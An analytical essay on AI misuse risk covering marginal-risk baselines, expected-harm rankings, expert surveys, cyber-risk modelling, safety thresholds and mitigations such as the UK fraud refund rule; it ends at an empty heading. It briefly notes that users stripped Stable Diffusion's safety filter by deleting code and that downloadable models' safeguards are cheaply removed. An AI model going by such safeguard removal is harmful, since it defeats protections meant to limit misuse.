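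A post on the forum LessWrong, titled *marginal risk is bs*, compares the marginal-risk argument to a laboratory that does dangerous virus research with poor security and excuses itself because other laboratories do the same. One commenter replied that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, so each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. This doesn't follow if the risks overlap. To adapt an example from the author's answer, suppose that three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Two developers create a 96 percent chance, and the third raises it to 99.2 percent. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points, although together they make catastrophe almost certain.

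*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies count the models they expect from rivals as part of what people could already do, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Williams and colleagues add that a company often cannot tell how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work, so it may relax its own safeguards by mistake. Two models with different strengths may also do more damage together than either could alone.

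Defenders of marginal risk can answer that these objections apply to one choice of baseline, and that a comparison is still necessary. I think they are right that it is necessary, because without one nobody can tell whether a safeguard prevents an attack or just sends the attacker to a search engine. Williams and colleagues themselves call the marginal approach generally sensible, and note that total risk is harder to measure. The remedy is to report two figures. Comparing a model with current alternatives shows what releasing it would change, and comparing it with a fixed point before modern AI shows how much risk has built up.

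A company controls its own releases but not the total risk from all companies' releases, so a limit on that total has to come from governments or from an agreement between companies. The limit also requires someone to keep measuring against the same baseline, which gets harder as people without access to AI become rarer. Comparison groups from earlier studies could help. Hong and colleagues measured how 76 novices performed in the summer of 2025 with the internet alone, and a team could set the same tasks to similar people using 2026 models and compare the results. The match would be imperfect because the new recruits would have more experience of using AI, but it would show whether the small and uncertain uplift of 2025 has grown.

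## How can the risks be ranked?

Expected harm puts frequent small harms and rare large ones on the same scale. If a thousand people lose $1,000 each to fraud, the total loss is $1 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion disaster has the same expected harm, although in most years nobody would see any sign of the risk.

Which risk to work on first depends on the expected harm, how much of that harm AI adds, how much of the added harm a mitigation would remove, and what the mitigation costs.

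### Four rankings of the same three risks

Every number in this example is invented. Fraud costs a country $200 million a year, and cyberattacks cost it $500 million. There is also a 0.1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, so its expected harm is $1 billion a year. AI accounts for 30 percent of the harm from fraud, 20 percent of the harm from cyberattacks and 10 percent of the expected harm from catastrophe. The government can buy one mitigation for each risk.

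| $ million a year | Fraud | Cyberattacks | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected harm | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Harm that AI adds | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of added harm that the mitigation removes | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Harm prevented | 12 | 10 | 50 |
| Cost of the mitigation | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Net gain | 9 | 5 | 30 |
| Harm prevented per dollar | $4.00 | $2.00 | $2.50 |

Catastrophe ranks first by total harm, followed by cyberattacks and then fraud. Catastrophe and cyberattacks tie if we count only the harm that AI adds. Fraud ranks above cyberattacks on net gain, because its mitigation is cheaper and removes a larger share of the added harm. Fraud ranks first per dollar spent, and cyberattacks rank last.

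Which ranking to use depends on the budget. With $28 million, the government can and should buy all three mitigations, because each prevents more harm than it costs. Ranking by harm prevented per dollar is most useful when money is short and the government can buy any amount of each mitigation. If it has only $20 million and must buy each mitigation whole, that ranking would lead it to buy the fraud and cyber mitigations for a net gain of $14 million, when the catastrophe mitigation alone would gain $30 million.

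A calculation of whether a mitigation is worthwhile should count the legitimate uses it blocks as well as the money spent on it. Such a calculation gives a dollar of harm the same weight as a dollar of lost benefit, which some people reject.

If the yearly chance of catastrophe is instead 0.01 percent, a tenth of the original figure, the expected harm falls to $100 million, of which AI adds $10 million. The mitigation then prevents $5 million of harm but still costs $20 million, so its net gain, previously the largest, becomes a loss of $15 million. It breaks even at a yearly probability of 0.04 percent.

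Nobody could learn from experience which probability is right, because even on the original figures the mitigation would prevent one catastrophe every 20,000 years on average. A bank can see within months whether a fraud filter has reduced its losses, but a government guarding against catastrophe has to rely on estimates.

### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains of risk in the MIT repository. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so 84 rated weapons and cyberattacks but 34 rated environmental harm.

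For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech, a research group behind the study, publishes the full scale. It covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
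| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts used the highest level that applied. They first assumed "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and then "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

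| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" is the only category limited to misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" covers the same abilities whether the harm comes from misuse, malfunction or an AI system pursuing its own goals. "False information" covers AI systems that mislead people inadvertently.

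Fraud, disinformation and security vulnerabilities in AI systems all ranked outside the top five, so their average severity was no higher than 3.44. On average, the experts still gave each of the 24 risks, including these three, at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigations. Between 93 and 103 experts claimed knowledge of each of the three, so the ratings don't come from just a handful of people.

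### Why severity is not expected harm

A risk's average severity is the sum of each severity level's number multiplied by its probability. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk has a 20 percent chance of negligible harm, 30 percent each of minor and substantial harm, 15 percent of severe harm and 5 percent of catastrophic harm. With the levels numbered from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, the score is 2.55.

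Ranking risks by their probability-weighted average severity score can give a different order from ranking them by expected harm. Each step up the severity scale adds one point to the score, but usually multiplies the financial loss by about a hundred. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, so it scores 3. Another has a 60 percent chance of negligible harm and a 40 percent chance of catastrophic harm, so it scores 2.6. The second risk ranks lower, even though its expected loss is at least $40 billion and the first would cost at most $100 million.

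The published scores have a milder version of this problem. False information and dangerous capabilities are only 0.05 points apart, although the experts thought dangerous capabilities were much more likely to cause a catastrophe. For someone mainly concerned about extreme harm, the probability of catastrophe is more informative than the average score.

Comparing kinds of harm is also difficult. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion. Treating these as equivalent would value a life at $100,000, whereas American regulators typically use more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equally bad, and suggest that the harm of authoritarian lock-in might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million.

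It is also unclear whether $100 billion means the cost of one disaster or the total over five years. If AI-enabled scams cost the world $20 billion a year, their combined losses would reach the catastrophic level by 2030, but no single scam would come close. At least one expert seems to have used the combined losses, arguing that the cost of scams was already well past the catastrophic level.

Another expert asked whether harm meant all the harm involving AI or only the difference from a world without it. The first two rows of the table in the invented example show these two measures, which can differ greatly. The experts were asked about harm "from" each risk, which could mean either.

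### How far to trust the 21 percent

Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 20 percent chance happen about a fifth of the time. Nobody has checked whether these experts are calibrated on these risks, and there is no track record of such catastrophes to check their estimates against.

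The figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and the experts rated their own specialisms. Saeri and colleagues cite research on long-range forecasting in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent. Those estimates aren't directly comparable with the survey's, because at least one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, but that difference may not explain the whole gap.

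Averages also hide disagreement, and the experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes. For example, if eight people on a panel of ten said 5 percent and two said 85 percent, the average would be 21 percent, a figure none of them believed. The published range for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1 to 27.5 percent, reflects uncertainty about the average and doesn't show how far apart individual experts were.

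Saeri and colleagues defend the results by arguing that they agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is reasonable support for the claim that these risks deserve attention, but much weaker support for a particular spending decision, since a tenfold error was enough to reverse the conclusion in the invented example.

Citing guidelines for dams, Saeri and colleagues also argue that many risk management systems would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and 18 of the 24 risks reach that level under business as usual. But engineers can estimate a dam's chance of failure partly from records of floods and past failures, whereas the AI figures rest mostly on judgement, so a limit designed for dams doesn't transfer easily to AI. Saeri and colleagues use 10 percent only as a reference level for comparing the risks, and say that small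 changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it.

The 24 probabilities shouldn't be added together either. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and one catastrophe might trigger others.

### What the experts said worried them

All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they specialised in those risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by power centralisation (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent), although disinformation was outside the top five for severity. The largest reported gap between the two rankings was for overreliance on AI systems, which came eighth for concern but 20th for severity.

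Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have picked risks that are prominent in the news when judging matters outside their own field, or cared about something the severity scale left out. A person may also worry more about an almost certain moderate harm than about a worse but unlikely one. The severity ratings come from people who know the subject, but those people may also be the most inclined to think it important.

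### What the fall from 21 to 12 percent is worth

For weapons and cyberattacks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell by nine percentage points when they assumed pragmatic mitigations. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described these mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined better security at AI companies and another an international treaty. The researchers asked who should be responsible for the measures, but not which ones would work or what they would cost.

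The figure still allows a rough calculation. If every catastrophe did exactly $100 billion of harm, a nine-point fall would be worth $9 billion over five years. If the experts overestimated the fall tenfold, it would be worth $900 million. A package of measures that achieved the fall for $500 million would be worth buying in both cases. At $5 billion, it would be worth it only if the experts were roughly right.

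### Modelling a cyberattack step by step

Few people have a good sense of whether the risk of AI-enabled catastrophe is 2 percent or 20 percent, but a security specialist may have a reasonable idea of how often ransomware gangs attack and how much each attack costs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the risk into parts that specialists can estimate separately.

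They wanted an alternative to the usual practice at AI companies, which test whether a model has a dangerous capability and add safeguards if it does. This practice never measures the risk itself, so the companies can't say how much the safeguards reduce it. Murray and colleagues' method has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** With help from four security experts, they selected nine kinds of attack. One is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
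2. **Build a model of each.** They use four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker each year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They divide the attack itself into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
3. **Estimate the harm without AI.** They use records of past attacks, intelligence about criminal groups and a review by an expert.
4. **Choose indicators of AI capability.** They use scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of security tasks for AI systems.
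5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer picks a value for each factor from the range of estimates and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to produce a range of possible yearly losses.

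An invented example shows why the separate factors matter. Suppose 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly loss is $10 million. Now suppose that with AI there are 120 gangs, each makes 15 attempts a year, 6 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $220,000. No factor has risen by more than half, but the yearly loss has more than doubled, to about $23.8 million.

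Errors also multiply. If an expert overestimates each of the four factors by 50%, the final estimate is about five times too high.

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of the time increased the total harm in seven of the nine scenarios. They found that neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. All four factors contributed to the increase, but the most important one varied between scenarios. Among the stages of an attack, AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code there, and disrupting or damaging the victim's systems.

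Much of this depends on estimates by language models. Nine human experts estimated a single scenario in a two-round Delphi study. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the language models largely agreed with the humans about probabilities, but often gave much lower figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. They also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI.

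The human experts disagreed most about the same quantities. This is understandable, because estimates of the number of attackers have no upper limit, unlike probabilities, which can't exceed 100 percent. The disagreement also suggests that counting how many criminal groups carry out a type of attack might improve the model more than another test of AI capabilities.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They argue for publishing them anyway because critics can then see exactly which estimate they dispute. For example, someone who thinks a ransomware estimate is too high can point to the assumed number of gangs, whereas someone who thinks 21 percent is too high for weapons and cyberattacks has little specific to challenge.

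The model is also easier to update than a survey, because a new AI system's test scores can replace the old ones. But once AI systems can solve every task in both benchmarks, further improvements no longer change the estimate.

### From a model to a common threshold

AI companies differ in how they define the thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared three companies' policies on cyber risk in July 2026. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

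Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, which any company could exceed, together with a shared way of measuring it. For misuse they measure expected harm, calculated for each type of attack:

Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, subtract the second figure from the first, and add up the differences across all types of attack. The result corresponds to the harm that AI adds, shown in the second row of the invented table.

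The chance of success depends on how the parts of an attack fit together. If an attacker must complete several stages, the model multiplies their probabilities. With five stages and an 80 percent chance of passing each, an attack succeeds 33 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90 percent, the attack succeeds 59 percent of the time. But attackers often need only one way into a network. If a deceptive email works 30 percent of the time and an unpatched flaw works 20 percent of the time, and the two are independent, an attacker who tries both gets in 44 percent of the time. Blocking only the email route would still leave a 20 percent chance of entry. (These percentages are invented.)

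Anterola and colleagues then multiply the harm by a number that depends on how the company releases the model. This multiplier is 1 for ordinary public access through the company's own service and lower for access limited to trusted customers. It may be higher for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards. To use invented figures again, suppose a model adds $2 billion of harm a year with ordinary access, and the threshold is $1 billion. A multiplier of 0.2 for trusted customers would reduce the harm to $400 million, below the threshold, while a multiplier of 3 for open release would raise it to $6 billion.

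This is useful because a company can reduce the harm without making the model less capable. But the multipliers are the weakest part of the calculation. Anterola and colleagues chose the multipliers, success probabilities and numbers of attacks as illustrations, and they say that evidence on the effect of release conditions is especially thin. A company that wanted to release a model could argue for a convenient multiplier, and an auditor would have little data to refute it.

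The current cost of cybercrime is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's complaint centre recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's figure as a lower bound because it includes only what victims reported. If AI increased cybercrime by 1 percent, the added harm would be $5 billion a year on the central estimate but only $166 million on the FBI's figure.

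There is no agreed threshold for a "catastrophic" risk. California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI, applies the term to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The catastrophic level in the Delphi study starts at a million deaths or $100 billion. A company could therefore truthfully report a low risk of catastrophe under the Delphi study's definition and a much higher risk under SB-53's.

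Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to set a defensible number for biological weapons. This gap is serious because the worst misuse may involve biology. If a ranking included only risks with good estimates, it would leave out biological weapons, and policymakers would be treating an unknown risk as if it were zero.

A better approach is to work out the break-even probability, as with the 0.04 percent in the invented example. Policymakers can then ask whether the real probability is plausibly higher, which is often easier than estimating it exactly. If a safeguard is cheap and the possible harm is enormous, even a very low probability may justify the safeguard.

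### When a score is more practical

Guru and colleagues gave banned accounts risk scores out of 100. Each score has three components: how threatening the user is, how much the AI model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Scores like these suit an investigator who has to decide which of several hundred suspicious accounts to examine first and can't build a model for each one.

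Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any of these will fail. Guru and colleagues add their components instead, because multiplying can give a score of zero to cases a company would want to know about. For example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent might accidentally produce a working attack program that can spread by itself. Multiplying would give zero because the user has no harmful intent. It would also give zero if a user with clear malicious intent built working malware but investigators knew of no victim.

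Addition keeps these cases visible, but it lets a high score on one component make up for a zero on another. Suppose each component is scored from 0 to 10. A skilled hacker gets nothing useful from the AI model and attacks a hospital anyway. That attack scores 9 for threat, 0 for the model's contribution and 9 for impact. A less skilled user gets substantial help from the model with a smaller attack, which scores 6 on all three. Both attacks total 18, but a better safeguard on the model would have prevented only the smaller one.

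The scores also have no unit. An account with a score of 80 isn't necessarily twice as harmful as one with a score of 40, and nobody can compare either score with the cost of a safeguard.

Multiplication gives zero for the malware with no known victim only if the investigator counts an unknown impact as no impact. The investigator could instead estimate a 10 percent chance that the user deploys the malware, a 40 percent chance that it then works, and $5 million of damage if it does, which gives an expected harm of $200,000. These invented figures are guesses, and producing them for 832 accounts would take a lot of work. Adding up a rough score is therefore a sensible shortcut for choosing which account to examine next, but it is a poor basis for dividing a budget between fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

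Guru and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on the user's technical skill. When they removed skill from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking as a whole barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean an identical order). This is good evidence that the ranking is stable, but it doesn't show that the ranking reflects harm accurately. A stronger test would score accounts using only what investigators knew before an attack, then check whether the high-scoring users went on to do more damage.

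## Where can mitigation act, and does it work?

A risk's priority depends partly on how much harm a mitigation would prevent, but nobody has measured this for most mitigations. This section first describes where mitigations can act, then discusses the few whose effects have been measured.

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a three-step "Misuse Chain" in which someone acquires the capabilities for the misuse, the misuse harms people, and others respond. Mitigation can limit the capabilities or access to them, reduce the harm once the misuse has begun, or punish the culprit or compensate the victim afterwards.

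Some of these capabilities do not involve AI. Someone who designs a poison with a drug-discovery model still has to make it, and export controls on chemical weapons mostly restrict ingredients rather than information.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures at the later steps, because by then people know more about the situation. They make exceptions where later measures don't work well enough, where the harm would be very large, or where a restriction would hardly affect legitimate users.

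### A cloned voice at each step

Suppose a fraudster copies a young man's voice from a video he posted, rings his grandmother and asks her to send £4,000 for a lawyer.

The speech company could have refused to copy a voice without the speaker's consent, checked its customers' identities, or shut out known scammers. Phone companies and banks control access to two other things the fraudster needs, a phone line and an account to receive the money. This is often a "mule" account, belonging to someone who passes the money on. If the fraudster uses a cloned celebrity to advertise a fake investment, the advertising platform could require proof of identity before running the advert.

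Some measures at this step make later measures work better, even though they don't prevent the call. For example, the speech company could put an inaudible mark in everything its software generates, which a phone company might detect. It could also keep records that the police could use to find the customer.

A grandmother who gets a call in an AI-cloned version of her grandson's voice can hang up and call him on his usual number. Her bank can check whether the name on the receiving account matches the one she typed, warn her, or hold the payment for a few hours. A delay helps because this kind of fraud depends on urgency, and it works just as well when the caller is a human mimic.

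Afterwards, the banks can freeze whatever money is left and refund her, the speech company can close the fraudster's account, and the police can prosecute.

### The 2025 taxonomy of mitigations

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, sort measures differently. They extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents and grouped them into four categories with 23 subcategories. The examples in this table apply their categories to the speech company:

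| Category | Share of mitigations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 30% | A board member answers for fraud risk |
| Technical and security | 12% | Generated speech carries a hidden mark |
| Operational processes | 36% | Staff check customers' identities |
| Transparency and accountability | 21% | The company publishes reports of scams that used its voices |

The remaining 2 percent fitted none of the categories. The taxonomy groups measures by the kind of work they involve, which helps a company divide up jobs, whereas the Misuse Chain groups them by where they interrupt the harm. Neither a bank's payment hold nor the grandmother's call to her grandson has an obvious place in the taxonomy because, as the authors acknowledge, the 13 documents mostly concern organisations that develop or deploy the most capable AI. A speech company could take measures in all four categories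 without changing anything about the phone line, the bank or the victim.

The shares also don't show which mitigations work, since the taxonomy doesn't assess the effectiveness or cost of any measure. Testing and auditing is the largest subcategory, with 127 mitigations, but a test reduces harm only if someone acts on the result.

### Did harm fall, or only harmful outputs?

AI companies usually report how often their models refuse harmful requests or how many accounts they have banned. Neither figure measures harm, since a fraudster blocked by one company may use another's model. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure whether safeguards in a speech generator or chatbot reduced the money people lose to fraud. Amazon retested a model it had altered and found that it no longer gave material help with planning radiological attacks. For any kind of misuse, this test comes closest to showing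 that safeguards reduce harm, but it measured written plans in a trial rather than actual harm.

The evidence on identity checks for advertisers is a little better. As an experiment, a reporter writing in the Taipei Times (2025) set out to buy about $300 worth of scam adverts from Meta. Meta's system blocked the reporter from targeting Taiwan or Singapore, which require advertiser verification, so the reporter chose the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil. If real fraudsters did the same, the checks would protect people in Taiwan partly by shifting scams to people in countries such as Brazil. Meta's own analyses concluded that verification would greatly reduce scam adverts, according to Communicate Online's *Meta Devised ‘Playbook’ to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals*, but this is a prediction about adverts and does not measure money lost.

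The best evidence on whether mitigation works comes from a British banking rule that doesn't act on AI systems. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that monthly losses to these "authorised push payment" (APP) scams over Britain's main instant-payment system were about 21 percent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall worth £73 million a year.

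The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group, and Frontier Economics relies partly on differences between firms. The five that had received the most fraud, relative to their total payments, cut it by 52 to 94 percent. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 percent, and some didn't cut it at all. We would expect this if the rule worked, because the worst firms faced the biggest bills. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next, so some of this difference would probably have appeared without the rule. Firms also said in interviews that the rule had prompted or accelerated many of their new controls, which makes it more likely that the rule caused at least part of the fall.

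Fraud might have grown without the rule, as more payments moved online and fraudsters got better AI tools. If so, the rule prevented more than £73 million of losses a year.

However, some fraud may have moved to payments to foreign accounts, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses on these payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that entire increase, the net reduction in losses would be only £34 million a year, less than the £44 million to £56 million that firms spend on prevention and compliance. That is a pessimistic assumption, and the two sets of figures date scams differently. Frontier Economics could not estimate how much fraud had moved, and made no deduction for it in its estimated net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

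The evaluation also cannot yet measure the effect on investment scams, because victims often take more than a year to report them. It covers scams with and without AI, so the effect on cloned-voice fraud could be larger or smaller than 21 percent.

This evidence also doesn't show that payment delays work, because banks introduced them over the same period as warnings, specialist teams and closer monitoring of incoming money, and nobody has separated their effects.

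Refunds are a response to harm, and the evidence on them is clearer. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54 to 65 percent. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher figure, 88 percent or £316 million over 18 months, but that figure excludes scams the rule doesn't cover. A refund moves the loss from the victim to the banks without making it smaller. The rule reduces the total loss only because banks that expect to pay for fraud try harder to stop it.

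Prosecutions and account bans might deter fraudsters, but there seems to be no recent study of whether either has reduced AI-enabled fraud. A before-and-after comparison like the British one is hardly possible for biological attacks, because they are too rare for anyone to notice a 20% drop.

### What AI developers cannot control

A developer controls only its own models, and its safeguards often lack the information needed to recognise misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. The attacker can split the job into finding people, reading their public profiles and writing a persuasive message, none of which is malicious in itself. The request to write the message doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud. Similarly,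 either a fraudster or a film-maker could ask a speech generator for the line "Gran, it's me, I've got a new number".

Models with downloadable weights are harder still to protect. Anderljung and Hazell point out that users could switch off the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by removing a few lines of code. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that small teams can cheaply remove safeguards from such models, and that some developers release models without any. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request.

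Some protections are harder to undo. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, or give each copy a fingerprint that appears in everything it produces, so investigators can trace a harmful image to a particular user. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safeguards can also deter people with little skill or determination.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. If that is right, restrictions on the best models mainly delay misuse. They may not even delay voice-cloning fraud, because a fraudster needs a convincing voice, not the most capable model.

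### The case for resilience

Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to put more effort into adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI capabilities that people already have. They divide it into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. To counter election manipulation, for example, a government could make interference a crime, platforms could help users check where a video came from, and in extreme cases officials could rerun the vote, as has happened in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia.

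Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation partly because AI models are getting cheaper to develop. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and within two years another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a government that relied only on controlling developers would have to supervise ever smaller organisations, and eventually perhaps individuals. Adaptation would also let people keep the beneficial uses that restrictions block. Bernardi and colleagues still see it as a complement to safeguards.

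Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model. Filters, secure browsers and staff training, for example, help defend against fraudulent emails. They also think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because many applications would share the same model and its weaknesses, and one leak could defeat the policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the history of computer security. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, software makers improved their browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster and paid people to report new ones. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

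They are probably right about fraud, which the British banks measurably reduced without any cooperation from AI companies. Their claim that AI tends to favour defenders in cybersecurity is more doubtful. In their May 2026 essay, they accept that AI could upset the balance between attack and defence, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids lack the capacity to defend themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments have neglected resilience. It requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a restriction on AI companies may need only one order from the executive. This is a good explanation, but it weakens their case for resilience, because if governments are this bad at building it, it may not be ready when people need it.

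### Is adaptation fast enough for a catastrophe?

British banks had tens of thousands of scam payments a month to learn from. Nobody can learn to handle engineered pandemics from repeated cases, because the first one could kill millions. Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and that this would be especially serious where the damage is irreversible.

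The Washington think tank CNAS similarly argues in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) that waiting for threats to appear would be "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks, because effective mitigations take time to develop. Anderljung and Hazell compare such risks with nuclear weapons, which governments try to stop other countries from acquiring because nobody can reliably defend against them.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that resilience includes measures that act before anyone is hurt. For biological weapons, they recommend that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and that governments track dangerous materials. These measures would work against attackers with or without AI. This is a good reply, but it leaves open whether the screening will be in place before the capability spreads.

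An invented example shows how restricting models and building defences can work together. Suppose a dangerous capability is about to become available in a downloadable model, and good DNA screening will take 24 months to build. While the model is available without that screening, there is a 1 percent chance per year of an attack that kills a million people. If restrictions delay the model by six months and work on screening starts now, the unprotected period shrinks from 24 months to 18, which prevents about 5,000 expected deaths. If the work starts only when the model appears, the unprotected period begins later but still lasts 24 months. So even a short delay can be very valuable for this kind of risk if someone uses the time to prepare.

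### Who should act, and who gets hurt?

In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to each AI risk and how responsible each was for addressing it. Developers of general-purpose AI had a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies had similar ratings for most of them. Users and the affected public had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, but the public's median responsibility rating was only 2 or 3 for most of them.

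The responsibility rating combined who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose actions contribute to the harm. These can be different actors. For example, a bank can stop a fraudulent payment even though it played no part in cloning the voice. The seven actor categories also have no clear place for a bank or phone company as a defender, except as a user of AI or one of its possible victims. The experts' emphasis on governments fits the British case better, because a regulator made the banks act.

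Saeri and colleagues describe the gap between responsibility and vulnerability as a form of moral hazard, in which people take too little care because others suffer the consequences. A developer that delays a product to make it safer loses sales to its competitors, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. The experts also thought that competition between developers was one of the most severe risks.

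Internal Meta documents that Reuters reviewed give figures for this kind of problem, although Meta sells the advertising here and does not supply the AI. Cavaglieri, in *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*, reports that Meta projected 2024 revenue of $16 billion from adverts for scams and banned goods. According to Horwitz and Tham, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud, and charged other likely scammers higher prices. The higher prices may deter some of them, but Meta also earns more from each suspicious advert it runs.

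Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion to implement and up to 4.8 percent of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion a year. Carrier Management (2025) reports another internal estimate, that rules making Meta liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. The estimates may cover different periods, but if they are roughly right, liability in those markets alone could cost Meta about as much as verifying every advertiser worldwide, and verification would start to make commercial sense.

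The British refund rule gives a bank that holds a fraudster's account a reason to look harder at who its customers are, because it now owes half the refund. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the head of the Payment Systems Regulator calls for a "step-change" from technology and phone companies as well. The regulator plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use to reach their victims.

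Making AI developers pay for cloned-voice fraud would be harder. The grandmother doesn't know which model produced the voice on the phone, and if the fraudster used a downloaded model, its developer may not know either. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that liability works poorly when causes are uncertain, and that it can discourage useful technology. The refund rule largely avoids the need to prove the cause, because the banks can see where the money went and nobody has to establish how the fraudster made the voice.

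## What benefits are lost when AI systems are restricted?

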